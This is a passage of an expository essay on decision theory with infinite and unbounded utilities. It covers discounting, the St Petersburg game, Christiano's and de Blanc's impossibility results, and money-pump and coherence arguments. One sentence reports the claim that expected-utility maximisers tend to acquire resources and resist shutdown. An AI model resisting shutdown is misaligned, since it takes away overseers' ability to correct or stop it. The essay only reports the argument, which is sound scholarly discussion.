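for every finite history $h$, with $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. The discount factor may vary from step to step, and the agent's preferences determine it. Nothing in the axioms requires it to be less than 1, so they don't show that a rational agent must discount.

Since the axioms cover only finite histories, Bowling and colleagues add a rule for policies that go on forever. An agent weakly prefers one policy to another if, for every $n$ past some point, it weakly prefers the first $n$ steps of the first policy to the first $n$ steps of the second. With $\gamma=1$, this is a form of overtaking. They prove that the agent then prefers the policy with the higher average reward or, if the averages are equal, the one with the higher bias. They describe the rule as a simple way to handle infinite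 sequences, but not the only one.

The agent's preferences over policies may therefore lack properties that its preferences over finite histories have. It can compare any two finite histories, but it has no preference between the policies that produce the two streams that keep exchanging the lead. Continuity can also fail. After $n$ steps, the head start is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the twos with probability $5/(n+1)$ and the late start otherwise. This probability is 1/20 after 99 steps and 1/200 after 999. Any fixed positive probability eventually makes the gamble better than the head start, so an agent can satisfy all four axioms at every finite length and still violate continuity over endless policies.

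Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, does cover endless processes. The objects of preference are pairs of a starting state and a policy that the agent follows forever. Four of the seven axioms are a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern ones, including continuity, so each endless process gets a real-valued utility from the start. The other three say that:

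- the agent is indifferent between policies that produce identical behaviour;
- its ranking of plans for the future is the same just before and just after it takes an action;
- if it follows a policy for $n$ steps and then switches to any other policy, the utility approaches that of never switching as $n$ grows.

The last axiom, horizon continuity, excludes the undiscounted agent. Suppose one policy yields an endless stream of ones and another an endless stream of twos. Following the first for $n$ steps and then switching to the second gives $n$ ones followed by endless twos. By Ord's method this is worth $2\omega-n$, which stays infinitely above $\omega$ however large $n$ is. Horizon continuity requires the advantage of switching to shrink to zero as $n$ grows. This condition differs from the Archimedean axiom, and Pitis presents it as a mild form of impatience, so the lower weight on the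 distant future is assumed rather than proved.

The axioms still allow more than ordinary discounting. The reward and the multiplier can both depend on the state and the action, and the multiplier can exceed 1 as long as there is discounting in the long run. Pitis imagines someone who walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down to a lower path but not climb back. A natural-looking set of utilities for the different routes satisfies all seven axioms, but no fixed discount factor reproduces it.

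Earlier writers had argued that the multiplier can never exceed 1, because utilities would grow without limit if a step with a larger multiplier were repeatedly added to the start of a history. Pitis replies that the agent may be unable to repeat the step forever, just as a chess player cannot keep making the same opening move.

With a multiplier above 1, a process can have finite utility even if one of its possible histories has infinite reward. Suppose each step gives one unit of reward and has an even chance of being the last, and the multiplier is 1.5. The utility $U$ satisfies $U=1+1.5\times\tfrac12 U$, so $U=4$. The history in which the process never ends has an infinite total, but its probability is 0.

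### When no policy is best

An agent that can rank all its options may still have no best one. Suppose an agent can claim a permanent income whenever it likes, and the income grows while it waits. If it waits $n$ steps, it gets nothing during the wait and then $n/(n+1)$ units at every step forever. It gets 0.5 units per step after waiting one step, 0.9 after waiting nine and 0.99 after waiting 99.

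Claiming the income one step later always gives a higher average, so it is better by the average criterion, by overtaking, by Blackwell's method and by Ord's sums. But an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so never claiming the income is the worst policy. The agent's ranking of these policies is complete and has no cycles, yet no policy is best, for the same reason that the numbers 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … have no largest member. Ord doesn't offer the hyperreal method as a solution to such problems, and a finer scale of value could not supply a best option.

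If only the average matters, the agent can settle for something close to the best. By waiting 99 steps, it gets within 0.01 of the highest average it could approach. If the total matters, the agent can't settle this way, because waiting one more step always gains it infinite reward. For example, waiting 100 steps instead of 99 raises the reward by 1/10,100 of a unit per step, which adds up to an infinite gain over an endless future. If the agent decides one step at a time and always takes the better of "claim now" and "claim after one more step", it never claims.

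Discounting gives the agent a best time to stop waiting. With a discount factor of 0.99, it does best by waiting 9 or 10 steps, which are equally good. At 0.9999 it should wait 99 or 100 steps, and the best time keeps moving later as the discount factor approaches 1. No policy is best at every discount factor close to 1, so no policy is Blackwell optimal. Discounting works because the income eventually grows too slowly to make up for the delay, which can happen even if the income has no upper limit. If $n$ waits secured $n$ units per step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would do best by waiting 99 or 100 steps. But if the agent were waiting for a single prize that doubled at every step, its discounted value would grow by a factor of 1.98 with each wait, and again there would be no best time to stop.

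None of this contradicts Blackwell's theorem, because the process needs a different state for every possible number of waits. If the income stopped growing after 1,000 waits, finitely many states would be enough, and waiting exactly 1,000 steps would be best. *Average, Sensitive and Blackwell Optimal Policies in Denumerable Markov Decision Chains* gives conditions that guarantee average optimality when the states form an endless list, and every finite process satisfies them automatically. (In the earlier example of the button that might give $I$, a single waiting state was enough to cause the problem, because the prize was infinite and the agent didn't mind how late it came.)

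Pitis proves that if an optimal policy exists, some stationary policy is optimal, but this doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Horizon continuity does exclude the undiscounted agent in this example, because it requires waiting $n$ steps and then claiming to become nearly as bad as waiting forever when $n$ is large. For this agent, claiming later is always better.

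## Finite rewards with no upper limit

The St Petersburg game pays $2^n$ units if a fair coin first lands heads on toss $n$. Every possible prize is finite, but the game still causes problems. Suppose an agent values every extra unit equally, is neutral to risk in gambles with finitely many possible results, and respects dominance even between gambles with infinitely many possible results.

A version of the game that stops after $n$ tosses is worth $n$ units to this agent. With a limit of 30 tosses, the largest prize is more than a billion units, but the gamble is worth only 30. The full game dominates every shortened version, so the agent would give up any finite reward to play, even though its chance of winning more than 8 units is only one in eight.

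### No outcome is exactly as good as the game

The game ranks above every finite reward but below anything better than all of them, so no outcome is exactly as good as the game. Russell and Isaacs point out that inventing new outcomes would not supply one. A one-in-six chance of a dollar is worth a sixth of a dollar, and if no coin has that value, we can imagine one that does. But any outcome we imagined to match the game would also be either no better than some finite reward, and so worse than the game, or better than all of them, and so better than the game.

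The same is true of any utility we give the game, because we can compare the game with a sure outcome that has that utility. Suppose we give the game the pair $(0,\infty)$, which ranks above every finite reward $(0,x)$ and below any chance of $I$. A sure outcome with that utility would still be better than the game, since the game always pays a finite amount. Theories of infinite utility usually give each outcome a utility, combine these into a utility for each lottery, and rank the lotteries accordingly. Russell and Isaacs conclude that no theory of this kind can describe our agent, whatever numbers it uses.

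### Ord's logarithm

Ord does give the game a value, using the same hyperreal method as for endless streams. At position $n$ of the sequence, he adds up the contributions from prizes of at most $n$ units. The prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on contribute one unit each, giving running totals of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, … The $n$th total is the base-2 logarithm of $n$, rounded down, so the game is worth $\lfloor\log_2\omega\rfloor$. This number is infinite but smaller than any positive real multiple of $\omega$, even a millionth of it. Ord calls such numbers lesser infinities.

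The value depends on how we arrange the sum. If we add the contributions toss by toss, the totals are 1, 2, 3, …, which is $\omega$. Ord's arrangement can also conflict with dominance. Suppose we add one unit to every prize, so that the prizes are 3, 5, 9 and so on. At position 8, the original game has a total of 3, but the improved game has only $\tfrac32+\tfrac54=2.75$, because its third prize, 9, is too large to count at that position. The same thing happens at every later power of 2. If the set of powers of 2 is in the ultrafilter, the improved game is worth slightly less than the original.

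Ord acknowledges a related defect in the method, that doubling a gamble's prizes doesn't reliably double its value. He suggests instead ordering the results by size and adding them up by probability. Adding one unit to every prize then raises the gamble's value by almost exactly one unit.

Neither arrangement avoids Russell and Isaacs's argument, as Ord recognises. Suppose a stream pays one unit at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and nothing at other steps. Its running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, so it has exactly the value that Ord first gives the game. But the stream's total reward exceeds every finite amount and the game always pays a finite amount, so an agent that swapped the stream for the game would be certain to regret it.

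Ord considers replying that no sure outcome is worth a lesser infinity, so that the game ranks above all finite outcomes and below all infinite ones. But this would prevent us from using lesser infinities for streams like the one above, and Ord wants a single method for both time and risk. His best guess is that we should instead drop the requirement that a lottery is never worth more than every one of its possible results. He notes that similar dominance arguments already have to fail elsewhere in the study of infinite value, but accepts that dropping the requirement is a drawback.

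### Two tickets

Russell and Isaacs show what the cost could be for Lin, a buyer who values every dollar equally:

1. Lin owns ticket $A$, which entitles her to play a St Petersburg game for dollars. Someone in Long Beach offers to swap it for ticket $B$, for a separate game with a different coin, and to add \$100. The return trip costs \$50.
2. Going and swapping would leave her with $B$ plus \$50, which she prefers to $A$, so she goes. (If she didn't prefer it, she would prefer $A$ plus \$50 to $B$, and we could tell the story with the tickets reversed.)
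3. On the doorstep, she learns that $B$'s coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, so $B$ pays \$16. Swapping would now get her \$116.
4. Her own ticket is still worth more than any finite sum to her, so she keeps it and goes home.

Lin ends up with $A$ minus \$50, when she could have stayed at home and had $A$. The loss did not depend on luck, because she would have kept $A$ even if $B$ had paid a billion dollars.

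If Lin could predict her own choice, she would stay at home, but Russell and Isaacs give another example for a buyer who plans ahead. The other ticket holder will visit Lin unless she pays \$50 to prevent it. If they meet, Lin will first learn what $A$ pays and can then swap it for $B$ at a cost of \$100. She knows that she will swap no matter what $A$ pays, since $B$ will still be undecided. She now considers $B$ minus \$100 worse than $A$ minus \$50, so she pays to prevent the visit. But if she had allowed the visit and kept $A$, she would have been \$50 better off in every case.

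Lin could avoid both losses by making a plan and sticking to it even when it no longer looks best. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, because decision theory would then guide only her choice of plan.

### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

Leonard Savage described a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election, and would also buy it if the Democrats won. It seems obvious that he should buy it without waiting for the result. Savage's Sure Thing Principle generalises this to questions with finitely many possible answers. Russell and Isaacs extend it to questions with an endless list of answers. Suppose that exactly one of the events $E_1,E_2,E_3,\ldots$ will happen, and that each has a positive probability. The Countable Sure Thing Principle requires that:

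- if $B$ is at least as good as $A$ given each event, then $B$ is at least as good as $A$ overall;
- if $B$ is also better than $A$ given at least one of the events, then $B$ is better than $A$ overall.

Lin violates this principle. If she learned the reward from $A$, whatever it was, she would prefer $B$, so the principle requires her to prefer $B$ now. But if she learned the reward from $B$, whatever it was, she would prefer $A$, so the principle also requires her to prefer $A$ now.

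In ordinary cases, agents that maximise expected utility never want to avoid free information before making a choice, but Lin does. She would rather commit herself to swapping than find out first what $B$ pays. She would also reject good advice from a friend who shares her beliefs and values, has seen what $B$ pays, and may only tell her what to do. Lin knows the friend is certain to tell her to keep $A$, but she still prefers to swap. A second friend who had seen only what $A$ pays would be equally certain to recommend the swap.

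Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that rationality does not require agents to avoid dominated options in infinite cases. One of their arguments is that when there are infinitely many strategies, each may be worse than some other one, and an agent can hardly be blamed for choosing a dominated strategy if there is no other kind. Russell and Isaacs reply that Lin had only three strategies, and that neither going and keeping her ticket nor going and swapping it dominates staying.

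The other argument is that each decision in a series can be reasonable even if the series leads to a loss, because the earlier self can't control the later one. Russell and Isaacs answer that this argument doesn't depend on infinity. If it excuses Lin, it also excuses people who lose money by violating Savage's principle in finite cases, and such losses are among the main reasons for accepting the principle. Their case therefore depends on accepting the argument from losses in finite cases. Anyone who does accept it needs to explain why it stops working when the list of possible answers is endless.

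Nobody could sell Lin a real St Petersburg ticket. If the bank can pay at most $2^{40}$ dollars (just over a trillion), and pays this amount whenever the first 39 tosses all land tails, the ticket is worth only \$41 to her, so she would gladly take the \$116. This protects her from losing money in practice, but it doesn't answer the objection that her preferences would lead her to a sure loss if such tickets existed.

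### Why an infinite prize causes no such trouble

An agent that accepts the Countable Sure Thing Principle can still value $I$ infinitely, but it can't value finite rewards without limit.

If preferences depend only on the probabilities of outcomes, the principle becomes an infinite version of independence, called Countable Independence. It requires that when infinitely many lotteries are mixed in fixed proportions, replacing some of them with better ones, and none with worse ones, improves the mixture. The St Petersburg game is a mixture of its prizes in the proportions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It is also a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself in the same proportions. Our agent prefers the game to each of its prizes, so by Countable Independence the game would have to be better than itself.

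An agent that satisfies Countable Independence therefore can't rank any lottery above all its possible results. An infinite outcome doesn't create such a lottery, because a gamble between $I$ and $Z$ is never better than $I$.

Russell and Isaacs call the general requirement Limitedness. $Y$ is at least twice as good as $X$, relative to $Z$, if an even chance of $Y$ or $Z$ is at least as good as $X$ for certain. Limitedness rules out an endless sequence of lotteries in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to the same $Z$. Rewards of 2, 4, 8 and so on form such a sequence for Lin. The rings of the bell also form one for an agent that values each extra ring infinitely more than all the earlier ones.

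But no such sequence exists for our original agent if $Z$, $F$ and $I$ are its only outcomes. Starting from a 1% chance of $I$, the agent can double its chance six times, to 64%, but a seventh doubling would require a 128% chance. Russell and Isaacs give the same example with Maggie, who considers a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, and the park better than staying at home.

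### Russell's theorem

*Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell, 2020) studies lotteries with finitely or countably infinitely many possible outcomes. It proves that an agent's complete and transitive preferences over these lotteries satisfy Countable Independence if and only if we can represent them with lexicographic lists, as in Hausner's theorem, whose entries all lie between −1 and 1. If continuity also holds, one bounded number for each outcome is enough. Hausner's theorem uses ordinary independence and doesn't require bounded entries.

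The lists can be transfinite, with an entry for every whole number, then further entries after those, and so on. The positions are numbered by Cantor's ordinals, so any set of levels has a most important member, and two different lists always have a first entry where they differ. The levels can therefore continue downwards forever but not upwards. Russell and Isaacs note that an agent can rank today's happiness infinitely above tomorrow's, tomorrow's infinitely above the next day's, and so on without end. It cannot treat each day's happiness as infinitely more important than the previous day's.

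For an example with two levels, let

$$u(I)=(1,0), \qquad u(x)=\left(0,\frac{x}{1+x}\right).$$

From best to worst, some options are then worth:

| Option | Utility |
|---|---|
| One-in-a-trillion chance of $I$, otherwise nothing | $(10^{-12},\,0)$ |
| 99 units for certain | (0, 0.99) |
| 4 units for certain | (0, 0.8) |
| The St Petersburg game | (0, 0.764) |
| 3 units for certain | (0, 0.75) |

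This agent prefers any chance of $I$ to any finite reward, but the St Petersburg game is worth only about 3.25 units to it. In Lin's position, it would swap if it learned that ticket $B$ paid 16 units.

The infinite prize at the top does not prevent Lin's problem. If we set $u(x)=(0,x)$ instead, the top level is still bounded, but St Petersburg tickets all tie there, so the agent compares them using the second entry, which is unbounded. Avoiding the problem therefore requires bounds at every level.

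As with any bounded utility, the drawback is that the agent no longer values every unit equally. With the gentler function $x/(K+x)$, where $K$ is a million, it values the game at about 19 units.

The theorem also shows why infinite utilities and unbounded utilities are separate problems. Russell warns that giving up continuity would not avoid the difficulties of the St Petersburg game. Lin already satisfies continuity for gambles with finitely many results, and letting her violate it would not change how she compares the two tickets.

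Russell and Isaacs are not sure that we should accept these limits. They quote the philosopher Vann McGee, who objected that bounded utility requires absurd indifference to the distant future. He argued that you would have to give up a thousand years of perfect happiness, starting at some future date, for a Snickers bar today. His argument assumes that the Snickers bar adds the same utility whatever happens later, which an agent with bounded utility might deny.

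An example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne avoids that assumption. Methuselah says he would give up a certain dollar for any nonzero chance of extra years of life, however small, as long as the number of years is large enough. His preferences seem reasonable. But unless he values some finite number of extra years infinitely more than a dollar, we can use his preferences to construct a lottery over lifespans that he prefers to every lifespan it could give him. He then faces the same losses as Lin. Russell and Isaacs find both the preferences and the argument against them persuasive, and leave the conflict unresolved.

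### Real-valued utility must be bounded

For agents with real-valued utilities, we can prove the need for a limit in a few lines. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* considers an agent that maximises expected utility over every lottery, including those with infinitely many possible results. Suppose its utilities have no upper bound. Then for each $n$ we can find an outcome $x_n$ with a utility of at least $2^n$. The lottery that gives $x_n$ with probability $1/2^n$ has an expected utility of at least

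$$\tfrac12\cdot2+\tfrac14\cdot4+\tfrac18\cdot8+\cdots=1+1+1+\cdots,$$

which is not a real number. The same argument with large negative utilities shows that there must also be a lower bound.

The problem isn't solved by assuming that extra reward matters less and less to the agent. If the utility of $x$ units is $\log_2 x$, the original St Petersburg game has an expected utility of only 2. But we can raise the prizes to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the last. Their utilities are then 2, 4, 8, 16, …, so the expected utility is infinite.

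The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't require this limit, because it covers only lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. The essay proves that an agent can satisfy all four axioms and still rank infinite lotteries without regard to expected utility. For example, it could be indifferent among all outcomes but prefer some infinite lottery to every one of them. Maximising expected utility over infinite lotteries is a further assumption, which the essay calls the extended von Neumann–Morgenstern hypothesis.

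### Christiano's impossibility results

We might hope to keep unbounded utility by giving up real-valued utilities, or even complete preferences. Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, proves that this is not enough. The weakest of his results concerns any relation "is better than" between lotteries, with no assumption that preferences are complete or transitive or that a utility function exists. The relation cannot satisfy all three of these conditions:

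- Antisymmetry: $A$ and $B$ are never each better than the other.
- Unbounded utilities: there are outcomes $Z,X_1,X_2,\ldots$ such that an even chance of $X_1$ or $Z$ is better than $Z$, an even chance of $X_2$ or $Z$ is better than $X_1$, an even chance of $X_3$ or $Z$ is better than $X_2$, and so on.
- Dominance: if we replace every lottery in a finite or endless mixture with a better one, the mixture improves.

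For the proof, let

$$L=\tfrac12Z+\tfrac14X_1+\tfrac18X_2+\cdots.$$

Now replace $Z$ with an even chance of $Z$ or $X_1$, replace $X_1$ with an even chance of $Z$ or $X_2$, and so on. Each replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better than $L$. The new lottery is

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12Z+\tfrac12X_1\right)+\tfrac14\left(\tfrac12Z+\tfrac12X_2\right)+\tfrac18\left(\tfrac12Z+\tfrac12X_3\right)+\cdots.$$

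But if we add up the chances of each outcome, we get $L$ again. So $L$ is better than itself, which antisymmetry forbids.

If there are also unlimited losses, a weaker form of dominance leads to a contradiction. It requires only that a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some outcome is itself better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. Suppose a lottery has prizes of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we group the prizes in pairs from the start, each pair is bad on average:

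$$\tfrac12-\tfrac34=-\tfrac14, \qquad \tfrac98-\tfrac{27}{16}=-\tfrac9{16}, \qquad \ldots$$

If we set the first prize aside and pair the rest, every part is good:

$$\tfrac12, \qquad -\tfrac34+\tfrac98=\tfrac38, \qquad -\tfrac{27}{16}+\tfrac{81}{32}=\tfrac{27}{32}, \qquad \ldots$$

The lottery is therefore both worse and better than getting nothing.

Christiano's third result replaces dominance with a rule about indifference. If several lotteries are each as good as some outcome, then any mixture of them must also be as good as that outcome. He also assumes transitivity, and that an even mixture of a better and a worse lottery lies strictly between them. Suppose the prizes are 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, with the same probabilities as before. If we pair the prizes starting from the first, each pair cancels, so the lottery is as good as nothing. But if we set the first prize aside and pair the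 rest, those pairs also cancel, which leaves an even chance of one unit, and so the same lottery is better than nothing.

Christiano thinks the easiest response is to give up unbounded utility. For anyone unwilling to do that, he suggests giving up preferences over probability distributions and finding another way to describe uncertainty. New number systems don't help, because the proofs don't use numbers.

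But the results don't exclude an infinite outcome. In a footnote, Christiano describes an agent that maximises its chance of the best of three outcomes and uses the middle outcome to break ties. Our agent has these preferences about $I$, $F$ and $Z$, and they satisfy his other conditions. They don't count as unbounded in his sense, because no outcome is more than twice as good as $I$.

### Leaving some lotteries out

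All these arguments require the agent to have preferences about lotteries with infinitely many outcomes and rapidly growing prizes. An agent that compares only some lotteries can have unbounded utilities. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) takes this approach to Savage's theory, whose axioms imply bounded utility, although Savage had not intended this. Wakker traces the problem to the requirement that an agent can compare all possible acts, because some acts have no finite expected utility when utility is unbounded. He knows of no sensible complete ordering of such acts.

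Wakker limits the theory to acts with finite expected utility and adds a condition called truncation-continuity. Roughly, if an option is better than some option with finitely many results, it must still be better when we cap its best results at a high enough level. A similar condition applies to its worst results. For example, a lottery that pays $n$ units with probability $1/2^n$ has no largest prize, but its expected reward is 2, and capping its prizes at 10 reduces this by about 0.002. Utility can then be unbounded, and the theory covers common distributions such as the normal distribution, but it doesn't rank the St Petersburg game.

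*Utility need not be bounded* proposes similar changes to Savage's axioms. The revised theory allows the St Petersburg game but gives it a secondary status, and excludes a version in which every second prize is a loss. One commenter objected that this is like claiming to have solved a voting paradox by excluding the elections in which it arises. People who think such a game might be possible have beliefs and preferences about it, which the theory leaves out. The author replied that anyone who insists on having preferences about everything must violate some reasonable-sounding axiom.

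Another option is to allow only lotteries with finitely many possible results. Christiano doubts that this makes sense if there are infinitely many decisions an agent might face. The agent's parents influence how it would act in all those decisions, so their choice has infinitely many possible results.

The exclusion also has to be total. If an agent thinks there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that it will play a St Petersburg game later whatever it does now, all its current options have infinite expected reward.

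### Weak and relative expectations

We could instead keep the troublesome lotteries and look for better ways to compare them. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, combine two proposals, which they illustrate with the Pasadena game. This is a version of the St Petersburg game in which the player wins $2^n/n$ units if the first head comes on an odd-numbered toss $n$, and loses that amount if it comes on an even-numbered toss. The contributions to the expected value are

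$$1-\tfrac12+\tfrac13-\tfrac14+\cdots.$$

The numbers add up to about 0.69 in this order. If we instead take two gains and then one loss each time, the same numbers add up to about 1.04. Because the total depends on the order, the game has no standard expected value.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed using what he called the weak expectation. If the average result becomes almost certain to lie as close as we like to some number as a game is played more and more times, that number is the game's weak expectation. For the Pasadena game, it is about 0.69. The St Petersburg game has no finite weak expectation, because having one requires that the chance of a prize larger than $x$, multiplied by $x$, shrink to 0 as $x$ grows. In the St Petersburg game, the chance of a prize larger than $2^n$ is $1/2^n$, so the product keeps returning to 1.

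Mark Colyvan proposed relative expectation, which compares two options state by state and then averages the differences. If we add one unit to every prize in the St Petersburg game, the difference is one unit however the coin lands, so the improved game is better by exactly one unit. The extended real numbers can't represent this, because both games have an expected value of $\infty$.

Relative expectation doesn't help Lin much. Her two tickets depend on different coins, and the difference between their payouts has no average, because its positive and negative parts are both infinite. The method therefore leaves $A$ and $B$ plus \$50 unranked, and allows her to go to Long Beach. But after she learns that $B$ pays \$16, it ranks $A$ above \$116, so she comes home with her old ticket. A rule against choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down can't help her by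 then. When she left the house, she turned down having $A$ without paying for the trip, and she likes both keeping and swapping her ticket after paying less than that option.

Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that lotteries without expected values are not just theoretical. He considers a risk-neutral person who judges actions by the total value of all lives, whenever they occur. In his model of the distant future, life spreads into clusters that eventually become too far apart to affect one another. Each cluster may die out or create new ones, and the average life may turn out to be good or bad. Very large totals, both positive and negative, are then likely enough that the expected value is undefined.

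If the person gives this model any positive probability, everything they could do, including saving a child's life, has an undefined expected value. Wilkinson argues that many proposed extensions of expected value fail to compare such options, but that a stronger extension may succeed. The alternative is a utility function that flattens out fast enough at extreme totals. This gives up risk neutrality, but the function need not be bounded to handle this particular distribution.

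### Agents that consider every computable environment

An agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment can't avoid lotteries of this kind. De Blanc (2007) proves this in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* for an agent that gives an input to an unknown function and cares about the output. Inputs and outputs are whole numbers, and the agent has seen the outputs for a finite set of inputs. It gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen. Each function's probability must stay above a positive lower limit that a computer can calculate from the function's program.

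De Blanc proves that if an agent's utilities are at least as large, in absolute value, as some unbounded function that a computer can calculate, then the expected utility of every untested input is undefined. So if a computer can calculate the agent's utilities, its expected utilities exist for all such inputs if and only if its utility function is bounded.

The proof relies on the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers. Let $B(n)$ be the largest output that any of the first $n$ programs gives for the input in question. For any computable function $f$, $B(n) \ge f(n)$ for infinitely many $n$. The agent's probabilities for these hypotheses can't shrink faster than some computable rate, so infinitely many of the utilities are large enough that their terms in the expected utility sum have absolute value at least 1. The sum therefore doesn't converge.

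De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends this to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, and whose utility depends on the whole sequence of its observations. The agent again gives every computable environment a positive probability with a computable lower limit. Its utility is "computably unbounded from above" if a program can find beginnings of observation sequences that guarantee a utility above any given number. For any policy the agent might follow:

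| If utility is computably unbounded | Expected utility is |
|---|---|
| From above | Undefined or $+\infty$ |
| From below | Undefined or $-\infty$ |
| From above and below | Undefined |

Such an agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies, even if it never considers an outcome with infinite utility.

De Blanc suggests four ways to avoid this. The agent could care about something other than its own observations, in which case the theorem doesn't apply, although a similar one might. It could have a utility function that no computer can calculate. One example is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's observations, which has no upper limit but gives finite expected utilities. The agent could consider fewer environments. The simplest solution, according to de Blanc, is to bound the utility function, which guarantees that every expected utility exists.

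More recent work takes a similar approach with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and maximises its expected discounted reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI to any continuous utility function and proves that an optimal policy exists. A utility function is continuous in this sense if observations in the distant future make little difference to the utility of a history. If the agent can make only finitely many different observations at each step, every continuous utility function is bounded, so de Blanc's theorem doesn't apply. For example, a utility function that counts the steps before some event is unbounded, because the event could always happen later, and so it isn't continuous.

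## What coherence arguments require of an agent that values something infinitely

An agent that ranks lotteries by their chance of $I$, and uses expected finite reward to break ties, has no real-valued utility function. A popular argument implies that such an agent will sooner or later throw away something it wants. EJT summarises the argument in three steps:

1. There are theorems which prove that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.
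2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent these agents as maximising expected utility.

People who use the argument often add that expected-utility maximisers tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown. If the argument's first step is right, and "utility" means real-valued utility, someone must be able to arrange a series of choices in which our agent gives something up for nothing.

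### What the theorems establish

We have seen that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't prove the first step. EJT went through the other theorems that writers cite for it, and they fall short too:

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it doesn't prove the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | It contains nothing about dominated strategies |
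| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It restricts beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

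EJT traces the first step to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who set out to derive expected utility from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities. EJT says Omohundro overlooked completeness and continuity.

Several commenters objected to EJT's title, *There are no coherence theorems*, because the theorems in the table obviously relate to coherence. EJT replied that people can use the name "coherence theorems" as they like. None of these theorems establishes the disputed claim that every agent without a utility function would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

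One commenter tried to supply the missing theorem by using money pumps to establish transitivity and completeness, and then applying the complete class theorem. EJT doubts that the pump for completeness works. Even if both pumps work, the argument doesn't apply to our agent. In EJT's outline, the proof of the complete class theorem uses a real-valued utility function to describe each policy as a list of real numbers. Our agent's preferences are already complete and transitive, but it has no such function.

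### How a money pump works

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a job offer from 1955. You have a contract for a full professorship at \$5,000. You would rather be an assistant professor at \$6,000, because the pay is much higher. You prefer an associate professorship at \$5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. For the same reason, you prefer the full professorship to the associate professorship. The dean lets you make each of these three swaps for a \$20 bribe, so you end up with your original contract and \$60 less.

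This works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. If you know there will be three offers, you can predict that you would pay for the last swap, so accepting the second would leave you with the full professorship but \$60 poorer. You like that outcome less than the assistant professorship, so you make the first swap, refuse the second, and end up with a job you prefer to the one you started with.

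Gustafsson therefore changes the offers so that looking ahead doesn't help. Suppose the dean announces the following plan:

1. You can pay \$20 now to keep the full professorship and hear no more offers.
2. If you refuse, the dean will offer you the associate professorship for free. Accepting it ends the matter.
3. If you refuse that too, the dean will offer you the assistant professorship for free.

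At the last offer, you would take the assistant professorship. So the second offer is a choice between the associate and assistant professorships, and you would choose the associate professorship. The first offer is then a choice between the full professorship with \$20 less and the associate professorship, so you pay the \$20. But you could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing every offer.

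The argument assumes that you know the offers in advance and choose only by comparing the options still open to you. You could escape it by planning to refuse every offer and sticking to the plan. Gustafsson replies that when the last offer comes, you would have to act against your own preference, and that having made a plan earlier is no reason to do so.

The same series of offers works against an agent that ignores differences of less than 0.1 percentage points in the chance of $I$. As we saw, such an agent can prefer a 0.84% chance (otherwise two units) to a 0.92% chance (otherwise one unit), the 0.92% chance to a 1% chance (otherwise nothing), and the 1% chance to the 0.84% chance. If it holds the 1% chance, someone can offer to leave it alone for a fee, then offer the 0.84% chance for free, and finally the 0.92% chance for free. The agent expects to end up with the 0.84% chance if it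 refuses to pay. It doesn't ignore a difference of 0.16 points, so it will pay any finite fee to keep the 1% chance, which it could have kept for free by declining every offer.

### A pump for independence

Agents can also lose money by violating independence. One example is the constrained agent from earlier, which keeps its chance of disaster at or below 1%. Its favourite option is a fair coin toss between a safe action with no reward and a risky one that gives 10 units but has a 2% chance of disaster.

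Now suppose that the toss will happen anyway, that the agent can switch to the safe action if the coin selects the risky one, and that it applies its limit separately to each decision. Once the coin has selected the risky action, the chance of disaster is 2%, so the agent would switch. It can predict this, so it expects no reward if it keeps the option of switching. Before the toss, it would give up one unit to have that option removed. But it could have kept the unit and faced the same gamble by not switching.

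Gustafsson's general argument for independence is that if you prefer $A$ to $B$, but reverse that preference when each is mixed with the same third lottery, you will pay to prevent yourself from making a later choice.

Our agent has no cycles in its preferences and satisfies independence, so neither of these money pumps works on it. It violates only continuity, so a money pump against it would have to exploit that violation.

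### Trying to pump an agent that ranks by levels

Our agent will give up a great deal for a tiny chance of $I$. If it has 1,000 units and someone offers it a one-in-a-million chance of $I$ in exchange for all of them, it accepts. It will almost certainly end up with nothing, but the trade isn't dominated, because in one case in a million the agent gets $I$.

To complete a money pump, the seller would have to buy the ticket back for no more than the original 1,000 units. But the agent won't sell its ticket for any finite amount. It would exchange the ticket only for one with a better chance, or for one with the same chance and some extra reward. Either trade would leave it better off, so no series of such trades could leave it with less than it had at the start.

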